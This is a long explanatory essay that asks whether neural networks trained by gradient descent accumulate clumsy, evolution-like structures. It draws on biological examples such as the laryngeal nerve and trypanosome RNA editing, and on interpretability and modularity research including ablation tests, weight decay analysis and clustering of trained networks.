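# Do Neural Networks Trained by Gradient Descent Accumulate Kludges as Evolution Does?

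## What is a kludge, and how would one recognise it in a network?

A kludge is a clumsy arrangement that works but that a designer starting afresh would not choose. Biologists find many in living bodies, and usually explain them by the way evolution makes new organs by altering old ones, which leaves detours, leftovers and awkward repairs. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognisers, also develop without anyone deciding what each part does. A training procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts millions or billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the network's outputs are good enough.

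If gradient descent leaves the same sort of mess in a network as evolution leaves in a body, networks will be harder to understand and edit. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, would like to understand a network one part at a time. Developers would like to delete dangerous knowledge or fix a fault without changing anything else. Both tasks are much easier if the network consists of modules, parts that each do one job, than if it consists of overlapping fixes.

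### Why natural selection leaves awkward designs

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French geneticist François Jacob (1977) contrasted natural selection with engineering. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the task, and if competent gets close to the best result that the technology of the time allows. A tinkerer has no definite plan and uses whatever is at hand, for example turning an old bicycle wheel into a roulette wheel. Jacob thought that no human activity closely resembles natural selection, but that tinkering is the best comparison.

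The comparison rests on three restrictions on natural selection. A mutation can spread because it helps its carriers now, but never because it will make something possible later. Every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. New structures have to be made from whatever the ancestors had. Jacob's example, which he took from the biologist Ernst Mayr, is the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant, oxygen-poor water swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger gullet surface took up more oxygen, so pouches in the wall gave an advantage at every size, and over time they became lungs.

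Tinkering describes how a thing came about, and it can produce something that works well, as it did with lungs. The usual example of a bad result is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which runs from the brain to the larynx (the voice box) and controls most of its muscles. The nerve goes down the neck into the chest, loops under one of the great arteries near the heart and climbs back up, though a direct route would be shorter. Wedel (2011), in *A Monument of Inefficiency*, traces the detour to the embryo. The nerve forms behind the vessels that will become the great arteries, when the embryo has no neck and its head and heart lie close together. Then the neck lengthens, the heart sinks into the chest, and the vessels drag the nerve down with them.

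McGill University puts the detour in humans at about 10 centimetres. The tallest giraffes have necks up to 2.4 metres long, and their full path from brain to larynx is close to 5 metres. Wedel estimates a path of more than 28 metres for *Supersaurus*, a dinosaur with a neck at least 14 metres long. The slowest fibres in the parent nerve of living animals conduct at half a metre per second. At that speed, a pain signal from the dinosaur's larynx would have taken almost a minute to reach its brain.

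Wedel uses rare human anomalies to explain why no lineage has evolved the direct route. In fewer than 1% of people, the right nerve runs straight to the larynx, but only where the main artery to the right arm has also developed abnormally, and the left nerve still loops. The left nerve is direct in about 0.04% of people, always those whose internal organs are mirror-reversed, and in them the right nerve loops instead. No known variant makes both nerves direct. So each half of a better arrangement occurs in some living people, but the changes that embryonic development produces do not lead to both halves at once.

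Giraffes instead have faster nerve fibres, which are larger and carry more myelin, the insulation that speeds conduction. This makes up for some of the lost time. In both humans and giraffes, the left nerve is longer than the right and contains more of the large, fast fibres. These fibres look like a patch, a later addition that corrects or masks an earlier mechanism without replacing it.

### Kludge, spandrel, vestige and neutral complexity

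Calling something a kludge is a judgement about how it is built today. Three related ideas are often confused with it, but they are claims about how the thing arose.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) took the word "spandrel" from architecture. Setting a dome on round arches unavoidably leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, each of these spaces holds a mosaic of an evangelist that fits so well that a visitor might suppose the builders made the space for the picture. A biological spandrel is likewise a feature that exists as a by-product of other features and was not itself selected for.

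Spandrels may be useless or very useful. Gould and Lewontin describe a chevron pattern, studied by the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, that recurs in the shells of molluscs. Many of the clams that have it live buried in sediment or have an outer layer that hides the colours. In one flattened species, *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent windows that let in light for the algae living beneath them. The use in that one species does not explain why the pattern exists in all the others. Gould and Lewontin made the same point about *Tyrannosaurus*, which may well have used its tiny front legs for something, but that use would not explain why they had shrunk from the longer limbs of its ancestors.

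A vestige is a structure that remains after losing its function. *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, a paper on what biologists mean by "function", suggests that a vestige can be recognised by the changes it has accumulated. Selection removes most changes to a part while it matters, but once it stops mattering, changes build up without harming the carrier. The paper gives the appendix as an example. Unlike a spandrel, a vestige once had a function of its own, and it may be clumsy only in the mild sense that the body still has to grow it.

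In constructive neutral evolution, a harmless surplus part later becomes indispensable without ever having made anything work better. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a clock. Somebody adds a gear with its own power source to a working clock, and nothing changes. Then the central gear loses its power. The new gear now drives the clock, which keeps time exactly as well as before but has one more part it would stop without.

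*On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 1999) sets out the general scheme, which requires an excess capacity (something whose loss would do no harm), a tendency for some mutations to occur more often than others, and interactions through which a change in one gene makes another gene necessary. Two variants are "neutral" if their fitness differs by much less than one divided by the effective population size, so that chance determines which of them spreads.

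The prime example comes from the trypanosomes, a group of single-celled parasites. Many genes in their mitochondria lack letters that a working protein requires. The cell copies such a gene into RNA and then inserts the missing letters, using short "guide" RNAs as templates. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, count over 1,000 guide RNAs and 70 proteins in this machinery, which only restores the RNA to its ancestral state.

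Stoltzfus argued that editing must have come before the deletions it corrects, rather than evolving to repair them. A guide RNA arises as a copy of a stretch of the gene, so a copy made after a deletion would lack the same letter and could not guide its return. The guide was therefore surplus at first, and it made the later deletion harmless. Once the deletion had spread through the population, the cell depended on the guide.

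Further deletions are then more likely than a return to the unedited gene, though no step in the whole sequence gave any trypanosome an advantage. Suppose a guide covers *n* possible editing sites and one letter is already missing. Undoing the change requires inserting a letter at one exact place, whereas a second deletion can occur at any of the other *n* − 1 sites. If deletions are *r* times as common as insertions, a step to two edited sites is *r*(*n* − 1) times as likely as a step back to none. In the long run, the chance that the gene has no edited sites settles at (*r* + 1)<sup>−*n*</sup>. With 12 sites and deletions four times as common as insertions, that is about one in 244 million.

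Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Irremediable complexity?* that this kind of ratchet may have produced complex cellular machines more generally. They call the protective effect of the surplus part "pre-suppression", meaning that the remedy exists before the fault. Some laboratory support comes from an experiment by Finnigan and colleagues, cited in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, which showed how gene duplication can make a ring of proteins in a fungal cell pump require more kinds of protein than before.

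### The adaptationist reply

Biologists who regard most traits as adaptations generally reply that anyone who calls a part clumsy or pointless has probably not understood its function. *Does constructive neutral evolution play an important role in the origin of cellular complexity* accepts that the neutral theory began as a welcome explanation of isolated oddities, but argues that as a general account it dismisses explanations by selection too easily.

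The inverted retina is the adaptationists' best case. In the vertebrate eye, the light-sensitive cells (photoreceptors) sit at the back of the retina and face away from the light, which must first cross several layers of other cells. In octopus eyes, which are otherwise very like ours, they face forward. The vertebrate arrangement measurably degrades the image. The photoreceptors' densely packed nuclei lie in the light's path, and *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity* found that retinas from mice without photoreceptors transmitted 49% more image detail than normal mouse retinas.

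The inverted retina also has benefits. *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina* describes long support cells, the Müller glia, that carry yellow-green light past the obstructing layers to the cone cells. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes an optical model of an array of these cells, which can transmit light because their refractive index is higher than that of the surrounding tissue. The layout also saves space because the retina's neurons fit into the gap that an eye needs anyway between lens and photoreceptors. This saving matters most in small eyes. Baden and Nilsson argue that the inverted design offers advantages that evolution might never have exploited if the retina had started the other way round.

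Cells that guide light past an obstacle could show that the retina's layout does little harm, or they could be a patch on a bad layout. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) presents a different structure, the tapetum, as compensation for the retina's orientation. The tapetum is a reflecting layer that makes the eyes of many animals shine at night, and it has evolved dozens of times among vertebrates. Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, explores whether the inversion was unavoidable given the way eyes formed. If it was, vertebrates could never have had forward-facing receptors, even if these might have worked better.

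Gould and Lewontin objected to adaptationism because its stories are too easy to make up. In one of their examples, David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds. The resident males attacked it, and their own mates, much more before the eggs were laid than afterwards. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it still matters. But he had used the same dummy at the same nests each time, and the birds may just have recognised it. Gould and Lewontin proposed the obvious check of showing the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

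Claims that something is a kludge need the same scrutiny. Failing to find a use for a part is weak evidence that it has none. Even Jacob went wrong with his last example of tinkering, the human brain. He described it as a new reasoning brain mounted on an old emotional one, like a jet engine on a horse cart, but neuroscientists have since abandoned the layered account of brain evolution he relied on. A claim that part of a network is a kludge should therefore state what would refute it.

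### The parts of a network

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights, which store whatever the network learns. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a shared channel called the residual stream. For each word or word fragment, the stream holds a list of numbers, *x*. A layer reads *x*, computes some function *f*(*x*) and adds it back, so the next layer receives *x* + *f*(*x*). Layers can only add to the stream, but a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Attention heads are among the components that read from and add to the stream, and they carry information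 from one position in the text to another.

SGD starts from random weights. It takes a small sample of the data, measures the error *L* on that sample, and calculates for every weight how a slight change would raise or lower the error. Then it moves all the weights at once by a small step in the direction that reduces the error most, *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η sets the step size. It repeats this with a new sample, often hundreds of thousands of times.

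A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". It usually corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the outputs of a layer's neurons. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour, such as completing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablation. They remove the component's output, or replace it with zero or its average value, and see what the network does worse. Neurologists reason the same way when they study brain injuries, but researchers can choose the injury and reverse it.

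In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. For example, two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on with strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and a function that turns negatives into zero removes this false signal. When two features are on together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features seldom coincide. A single neuron in such a network responds to several unrelated features, so the network will look disorganised to anyone who inspects it neuron by neuron, even if every feature has its own direction.

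### Four signs, and what would count against them

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra applied the biologists' categories to networks. Saphra criticised researchers for explaining structures in a finished network without asking how they arose, when some may be vestiges and others side effects of training. Saphra suggested repeating each analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved earlier in training. Developers can save checkpoints as often as they like, so they can have a more complete record than palaeontologists get from fossils.

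History alone does not make something a kludge, however. Calling a design clumsy implies a comparison with a better one, which is seldom known. The laryngeal nerve could run straight to the larynx, but nobody can write down the weights that a network translating French ought to have had. The comparison also has to be fair, since an alternative that needs twice as many neurons for the same accuracy is hardly an improvement. A fair comparison is possible in some cases, such as small arithmetic tasks with a known best method, or when a second network does equally well with fewer parts. In other cases the best available evidence is indirect, and each of the following signs has an explanation that does not involve a kludge, which an investigator should try to rule out.

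Duplicated mechanisms are probably the easiest to look for. The experimenter ablates each candidate alone and then both together. If the behaviour survives each single ablation but not the double one, the network has two ways of doing the same job (biologists call this degeneracy when the two differ in structure). This is weak evidence of a kludge if the mechanisms handle different inputs, or if the pair is measurably more accurate than either member, because then the second mechanism is useful. The test can also miss real duplication. Stoltzfus pointed out that after a gene duplicates, each copy can weaken as long as the other compensates, until the cell needs both. In his simulations, roughly 10–30% of redundant pairs ended up in this state. In a network with such a pair, ablating either member would do damage, so the test would miss the duplication even though it was gratuitous.

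Another sign of a kludge is that functions cannot be changed separately, so altering one behaviour also shifts another that seems unrelated. The opposite result is a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms only function A and damage to part B harms only function B. Finding one would be strong evidence against this kind of entanglement, and it is a real possibility, since even evolution produces separable modules under some conditions. Two weaker objections also need checking. The functions may share a step that any sensible programmer would have them share, as two programs might call the same sorting routine. Or the experimenter may have ablated the wrong thing, which is easy to do because of superposition. If ablating neurons disturbs both functions but removing a well-chosen direction disturbs only one, the method caused the apparent entanglement.

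Later parts that correct earlier ones are the network's version of the giraffe's fast fibres. To count as a patch, a part must have developed later in training than the part it corrects; being in a later layer is not enough. In the residual stream, a correction might appear as a component that regularly writes the negative of what an earlier component has written. Ablating the correcting component should bring the old error back. But a rough estimate followed by a refinement is also good engineering, and is how many numerical methods work. If checkpoints show that the two components developed together as halves of one calculation, the case for a patch is weak. If the correcting component developed first and the earlier-layer component went wrong only afterwards, the network resembles the trypanosomes, and the correction is not a patch.

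Finally, a network may contain parts that no longer do anything. Calling such a part a vestige implies that ablating it now changes nothing and that ablating it at some earlier checkpoint did harm. The first claim has to be tested on a wide range of inputs, because the part may matter only on rare ones. If the second claim is false, the part is spare capacity or a spandrel. Even a real vestige may appear useful under ablation. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes how this could happen. A better mechanism takes over an attention head's original job, but by then other components have adjusted to cancel the noise the head produces. Removing the head leaves the cancelling signal with nothing to cancel, so performance drops, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the head was doing useful work.

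## Does gradient descent work under the same constraints as evolution?

Natural selection produces awkward designs because of the restrictions it works under. A trained network should contain the same kinds of kludge only where training works under the same restrictions. Some of these restrictions also apply to SGD, but SGD lacks some of the pressures that give living things their orderly parts.

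### Small steps without foresight

SGD and natural selection both favour changes that help immediately. The gradient is the slope of the error at the network's current weights, so it gives no information about the error further away. SGD therefore moves away from a rearrangement that would first raise the error, even if it would later allow a much larger fall. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* describes both processes as "locally greedy". Buckman adds that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness.

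Both processes also depend on where they start. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the right answer requires a product of 1, which many pairs of weights give. Gradient descent in very small steps on the error (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)² keeps *w*₁² − *w*₂² at its starting value, because the two squares change at the same rate. Weights that start at 2 and 0 therefore end at about 2.06 and 0.49, and weights that start at 0 and 2 end at about 0.49 and 2.06. Both pairs compute the same function as a pair of 1s, but their sizes are unequal because the starting weights were.

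CuriousApe11 (2023) objected to the comparison with evolution in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, pointing out that natural selection shapes the layout of a brain and the rules by which it learns, whereas gradient descent sets the weights of a network whose layout people have already chosen. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes largely agreed in a reply, but noted that others, such as Steven Pinker, give such learning a smaller role. The objection matters less for kludges in general than for comparisons between networks and brains, because kludges such as the route of the laryngeal nerve are not learned. One can still ask whether structures built up by gradient steps acquire the same faults as those built up by mutation.

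### Two copies that have to agree

A mutation usually alters one gene or one stretch of DNA, while SGD adjusts every weight in each step. This matters most when two parts have to change together. Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism, with strengths *a* and *b*, and a later part works well only if they agree. Let the error be

*L* = ((*a* + *b*)/2 − 3)² + 4(*a* − *b*)².

The first term is smallest when the average strength is 3, and the second penalises any difference between the two copies. Both copies start at 1, so *L* = 4.

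The slope with respect to each strength is −2, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both to 1.2. They still agree, and *L* falls from 4 to 3.24. Suppose instead that a mutation raises *a* alone to 1.6. The average rises to 1.3, which brings the first term down to 2.89, but the disagreement adds 1.44. The total rises from 4 to 4.33, so selection would remove the mutant.

Evolution can still lower the error through small mutations. If *a* rises by *d* while *b* stays the same, the error becomes 4 − 2*d* + 4.25*d*², which is below 4 for any *d* between zero and about 0.47. The best single mutation, of about 0.24, lowers the error to 3.76. After that, a mutation that raises *b* past *a* lowers the error further, then one that raises *a* past *b* does, and the two can reach 3 in alternating steps. The more heavily the formula penalizes a difference between *a* and *b*, the smaller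 the mutations have to be. With 400 in place of 4 in the formula, only mutations below about 0.005 would lower the error.

SGD has a milder version of this problem. While the copies agree exactly, the disagreement term has zero gradient and does not affect the step. If they differ slightly, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 16η for step size η, so the difference grows when η is above 0.125. With the stricter penalty, the limit would be 0.00125. SGD then has to take small steps too, but it still moves both copies at once.

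### When evolution becomes gradient descent

The example suggests that the gap between the two processes should close as mutations get smaller. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a simple kind of evolution. The procedure repeatedly adds a small random number to every weight of a single network. It keeps any change that does not raise the error, and it keeps a change that raises the error by Δ*L* with probability e<sup>−βΔ*L*</sup>, where β sets how strict the selection is.

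As the mutations shrink, the weights follow gradient descent with added random noise and a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. The noise averages out over many independent runs, leaving ordinary gradient descent. If the procedure accepts only changes that do not raise the error, the average is instead "clipped" gradient descent, in which step length hardly depends on how steep the slope is.

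The two copies show why. A mutation that changes *a* by *e*₁ and *b* by *e*₂ changes the error by −2(*e*₁ + *e*₂), plus squared terms that include the penalty for disagreement, 4(*e*₁ − *e*₂)². For tiny mutations, this penalty is negligible compared with the linear term, so it no longer prevents a change to just one copy from reducing the error.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine curve, and on a deeper one with 7,489 parameters. In both cases the average over many runs came close to gradient descent. In a noisier version that sometimes accepted harmful mutations, the average still resembled gradient descent, but single runs looked little like it.

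The proof applies only to evolution in which every weight mutates at once, by a small amount. It excludes populations whose members interact, and mutations that change the layout of the network. Deleting a letter from a gene, or copying a whole gene, is not a small change to everything at once. A lineage is also a single run, so its accidents do not average out. A trained network is a single run too, and its accidents come from the random choice of data in SGD.

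SGD can adjust every weight separately in a single step, so kludges that persist because a better design needs several changes at once should be rarer in networks than in animals. The detour of the laryngeal nerve may be a kludge of this kind. But if a wide region of higher error separates a network from a better design, SGD will tend to stay where it is, as a population would.

### Survival, populations and the genome

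Unlike a lineage of animals, a network does not have to stay viable while it develops. Its output is useless at first, and a temporary rise in error does not end the training run. This freedom probably matters most early in training, when there is no working mechanism to preserve. Later, most of the network's behaviour depends on what it has already learned, and a step that breaks an existing mechanism usually raises the error, so SGD tends to build on what is there.

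An ordinary SGD run also trains only one network, so it has no population and no recombination (the mixing of genes from different parents). One pressure towards modularity may therefore be missing. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* studied simulated logic circuits that evolved in different local environments. According to the summary by senecio7 (2009, in *modularity*), circuits became highly optimised and non-modular as long as no local population died out. When populations occasionally died out, modular circuits evolved. Immigrants from neighbouring populations could then recombine their modules and adapt quickly to the vacant environment.

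The genome imposes another restriction. An organism inherits a set of instructions for growing its nerve connections, which is much smaller than a full list of them would be. Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the human genome at about 10⁹ bits, whereas specifying each connection in the cortex might take at least 10¹⁵. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold about 200 million bits, far more than the 90,000 needed at most to specify the wiring of its 302 neurons.

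Rules that an organism can reuse are especially useful when its genome is small. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is one short rule, but it can wire a grid of any size. To find out how much a small code can specify, Koulakov and colleagues trained one network to generate the weights of another. The generator, which plays the part of the genome, receives labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, a generator with 322 times fewer parameters gave 94% accuracy before the larger network had any training of its own, compared with about 98% from full training. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before training was still 79%.

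On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, accuracy was 76% with 92-fold compression and 89% after full training. Koulakov and colleagues trained the generators with SGD, so these results show that compact codes for good networks exist, but not how easily evolution would find them.

Reuse can also cause entanglement. If one instruction builds many structures, a mutation in it changes all of them, including those that were already fine. Most weights in a network aren't tied together this way, because training stores a separate number for each. Image networks and transformers are partial exceptions, since image networks often apply the same weights at every place in the picture and transformers apply the same weights at every position in the text. But a large language model has far more room for special cases than a genome does. Buckman raises this as a weakness of the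 comparison with evolution, since these models already have more parameters than human DNA has information.

### What weight decay does to leftovers and duplicates

Developers often add weight decay to training, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. In plain SGD, this has the same effect as adding an L2 penalty to the loss, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If a weight no longer affects the output, its error gradient is zero, so weight decay steadily shrinks it. If each step removes one ten-thousandth of the weight's current value, less than 1% of the original remains after 50,000 steps.

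Selection against an unused organ is much less dependable than weight decay. It acts only if growing the organ reduces survival or reproduction enough to matter; otherwise the organ persists until mutations wear it away. Weight decay acts on useless weights all the time, so vestiges should be less durable in networks trained with it. It also erases some harmless traces of the starting point. For example, it slowly pulls the lopsided pair of weights above, 2.06 and 0.49, towards a pair of 1s, because the squares of the first pair add up to about 4.47 and those of the second add up to only 2.

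Duplicates are another matter, because weight decay can favour or oppose them depending on the depth of the mechanism. Take a path of *D* weights in a row, whose product *c* is the strength of the whole path. The average of several squares is never smaller than their geometric mean, which here is |*c*|<sup>2/*D*</sup>. The squared weights therefore cost at least

*D*·|*c*|<sup>2/*D*</sup>,

and the path reaches this minimum when all its weights are equally large.

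Now replace the path with *k* separate copies, each of strength *c*/*k*, so that together they do the same job. The minimum cost is then *k*<sup>1 − 2/*D*</sup> times as large as before. For *c* = 1 and two copies, the numbers are:

| Weights in the path | Cost of one path | Cost of two half-strength copies |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 |

When each path has one weight, weight decay favours spreading the job over several inputs that carry the same signal. With two weights per path, it favours neither spreading the job nor using a single path, and with three or more it favours a single path.

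The calculation assumes that the paths are linear and share no weights. The second assumption matters in practice. If two paths differ only in which neuron they pass through, each has just two weights of its own, and the duplicate adds no penalty however deep the network is. This applies to a neuron in a transformer, which reads from the residual stream through one set of weights and writes back through another. Duplicating an attention head adds a larger penalty, because each copy also needs its own weights for determining which positions to draw on.

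AdamW, a relative of SGD that developers commonly use for language models, rescales the step for each weight, so its weight decay is not exactly a penalty on squared weights. Still, the derivation gives no reason to expect weight decay to remove duplicates in general. Weight decay should remove long, separate duplicate pathways more readily than duplicate neurons, but even a long duplicate may survive if it makes the output more accurate.

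### How evolution produces modules

A network trained by gradient descent can still be untidy, even though it escapes some of evolution's restrictions. Evolution also produces modules, and biologists have looked for the pressures responsible. Two particularly influential candidates are goals that change over time but remain different combinations of the same subgoals, and a penalty on connections.

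Kashtan and Alon proposed the changing goals in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). The overall problem their simulated networks had to solve changed from time to time, but it was always made of the same smaller problems. In one task, a network receives four pixels on the left and four on the right. It might first have to report whether both sides contain an object, and later whether either side does. Networks became modular under such goals, but networks evolving towards a fixed goal did not.

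A modular network needs little rewiring when the goal changes. Suppose one part outputs +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 otherwise, and another part does the same for the right. A final neuron adds the two outputs and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is zero or more. If the constant is −1, the answer is yes only when both sides contain an object, while a constant of 0 makes it yes when either side does. One small mutation can therefore switch the network between the two goals, whereas a network that mixes the two sides from the start might need many. Kashtan and Alon suggested that changing goals guide a population towards regions where good solutions to each goal lie close together.

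*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later presented a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model helps explain why modules appear quickly under such goals and why evolution can be much faster than under a constant goal. However, changing goals alone are not enough to produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters. Modularity also did not increase in a variant where only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

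Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if selection favours fewer and shorter connections. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether such selection is enough to produce modules, using the eight-pixel task with the goal fixed at "both sides". It compared 50 trials that selected for performance alone with 50 that also selected for a smaller summed squared length of all connections. Each trial evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. Selection took connection length into account only a quarter of the time, so performance remained more important.

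The modularity measure, *Q*, compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network of the same size. The median *Q* was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Dividing each network in two at its most natural boundary separated the left inputs from the right in 56% of trials with the cost and in none without it. The cost did not hurt performance, since the median network scored 100% with it and 98% without it.

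Modular networks also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took perfect networks from both groups and changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side". Networks evolved under the connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, while the others needed 65. When the goal changed from "either side" to "both sides", the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

Further runs ruled out several simpler explanations. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, and so did shuffling the positions of the inputs, so the effect did not depend on the left and right pixels being apart. Modules did not form when mutations that remove a connection were made ten times as common as mutations that add one. Networks with perfect performance existed at many levels of modularity, but those with the lowest connection cost were highly modular. Selection for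 performance alone therefore does little to move a population away from less modular networks, while a connection cost favours the modular ones.

The modules in these experiments began as a by-product of selection for less wiring, so they could be called spandrels, at least in origin. Clune and colleagues suggested that once some modularity exists and makes adaptation faster, selection for adaptability could increase it further.

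### Does ordinary training supply the same pressures?

Weight decay resembles a connection cost, but it penalizes a connection's squared size rather than its existence. Suppose a signal can pass through one connection of weight 1 or through two of weight about 0.71. The squares add up to about 1 either way, so the weight decay penalty is about the same. An L1 penalty, which sums absolute weights, would rise from 1 to about 1.41, and a count of connections would double.

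In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) made this argument more generally. An L2 penalty stays the same when a network rotates its signals into new combinations, so it does not discourage mixing separate channels of information. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Four separate channels would have been enough, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in early layers and unmixed them later. Adding random noise of constant size to the neurons did not prevent this mixing. Qian and colleagues showed that such noise is equivalent to an L2 penalty in a network with one hidden layer.

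Noise that grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, did produce four separate clusters. An active neuron then passes extra noise along every outgoing connection, which penalises connections to parts of the network that do not need its signal. But too much noise made the small networks less accurate. Pressure towards modules can therefore conflict with pressure towards accuracy, even on a task with an obvious modular solution.

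A direct comparison of L1 and L2 penalties supports the same conclusion. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks to apply five related arithmetic rules. They identified the weights that mattered most for each rule, disabled the others, and tested how well the network still applied the rule. With an L1 penalty, small sets of weights preserved performance on their own rule but did worse on the others. With an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength, the sets were much larger and preserved performance on their own rules less well.

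Shi and colleagues also scored how specialised the important weights were for single rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score after 5,000 passes through the data was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. The first layer remained much less specialised. Some sharing of first-layer weights between rules is probably sensible, since all five rules use the same inputs.

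SGD can thus find modular solutions when the training objective rewards them. *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* (2025) describes an earlier method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, that adds a penalty on connections to gradient training and makes networks more modular and easier to interpret. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), networks trained by trial and error to navigate developed separate modules for the two directions of movement as the connection penalty increased, but performance collapsed once the penalty passed a certain threshold. Ordinary weight decay is a poor substitute for these connection penalties.

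The form of the steps may also matter. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compared mutations that add a random number to an interaction with mutations that multiply it by a random number, which is closer to how biological mutations work. When the goals were modular, only multiplication led to modular networks. An interaction near zero changes very little when multiplied, so weak interactions tend to stay weak. SGD adds to each weight, but depth can have an effect similar to multiplication. If a path consists of two equal weights, its strength changes at a rate proportional to its current strength, so a weak path grows slowly at first. Deep networks may therefore have a mild tendency towards sparse connections that single-layer networks lack.

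The goal does not usually change during training in Kashtan and Alon's sense either. SGD samples from one mixture of data, and the goal is always to predict that data well, so a network gains nothing from being easy to rewire for a future goal. But the mixture contains problems that share parts. Predicting the next word of a recipe, a proof or a love letter takes much the same grammar but different knowledge and reasoning. This variety might encourage separate parts to form in the network.

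Functions do become separated in large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activity with activity from a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

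The models' training error does not penalise active neurons, so Han and colleagues concluded that functional specialisation can arise without the energy constraints that brains face. This is compatible with the mixing that Qian and colleagues found, because a network could have specialised neurons within thoroughly mixed wiring. Han and colleagues measured which neurons matter most for a task, while Qian and colleagues measured whether connections form separate channels.

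## Do trained networks divide into modules?

Some researchers test a trained network for modules by checking whether its connections divide it into groups of neurons that are only weakly linked to each other. Others damage part of the network and record which functions get worse, which tests more directly whether functions are entangled.

### Cutting a network where its connections are weakest

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. A cluster is a set of neurons with strong lines inside it and weak lines to the rest of the network. To score a division into clusters *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ, they used the normalised cut:

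n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ).

*W* is the total strength of the lines that leave the cluster. The volume, vol, is the summed strength of the lines attached to each neuron in the cluster, so a line between two members counts twice. For example, if a network has two clusters, with lines of total strength 4 inside each and 2 between them, each cluster has a volume of 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of clusters gives 0.2, so roughly 20% of the connection strength attached to a cluster crosses its border.

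Any network with few or very unequal weights will have some weakly linked groups by chance, so a low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modules. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and computed the n-cut of each shuffled copy. A network counts as clusterable in this relative sense if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

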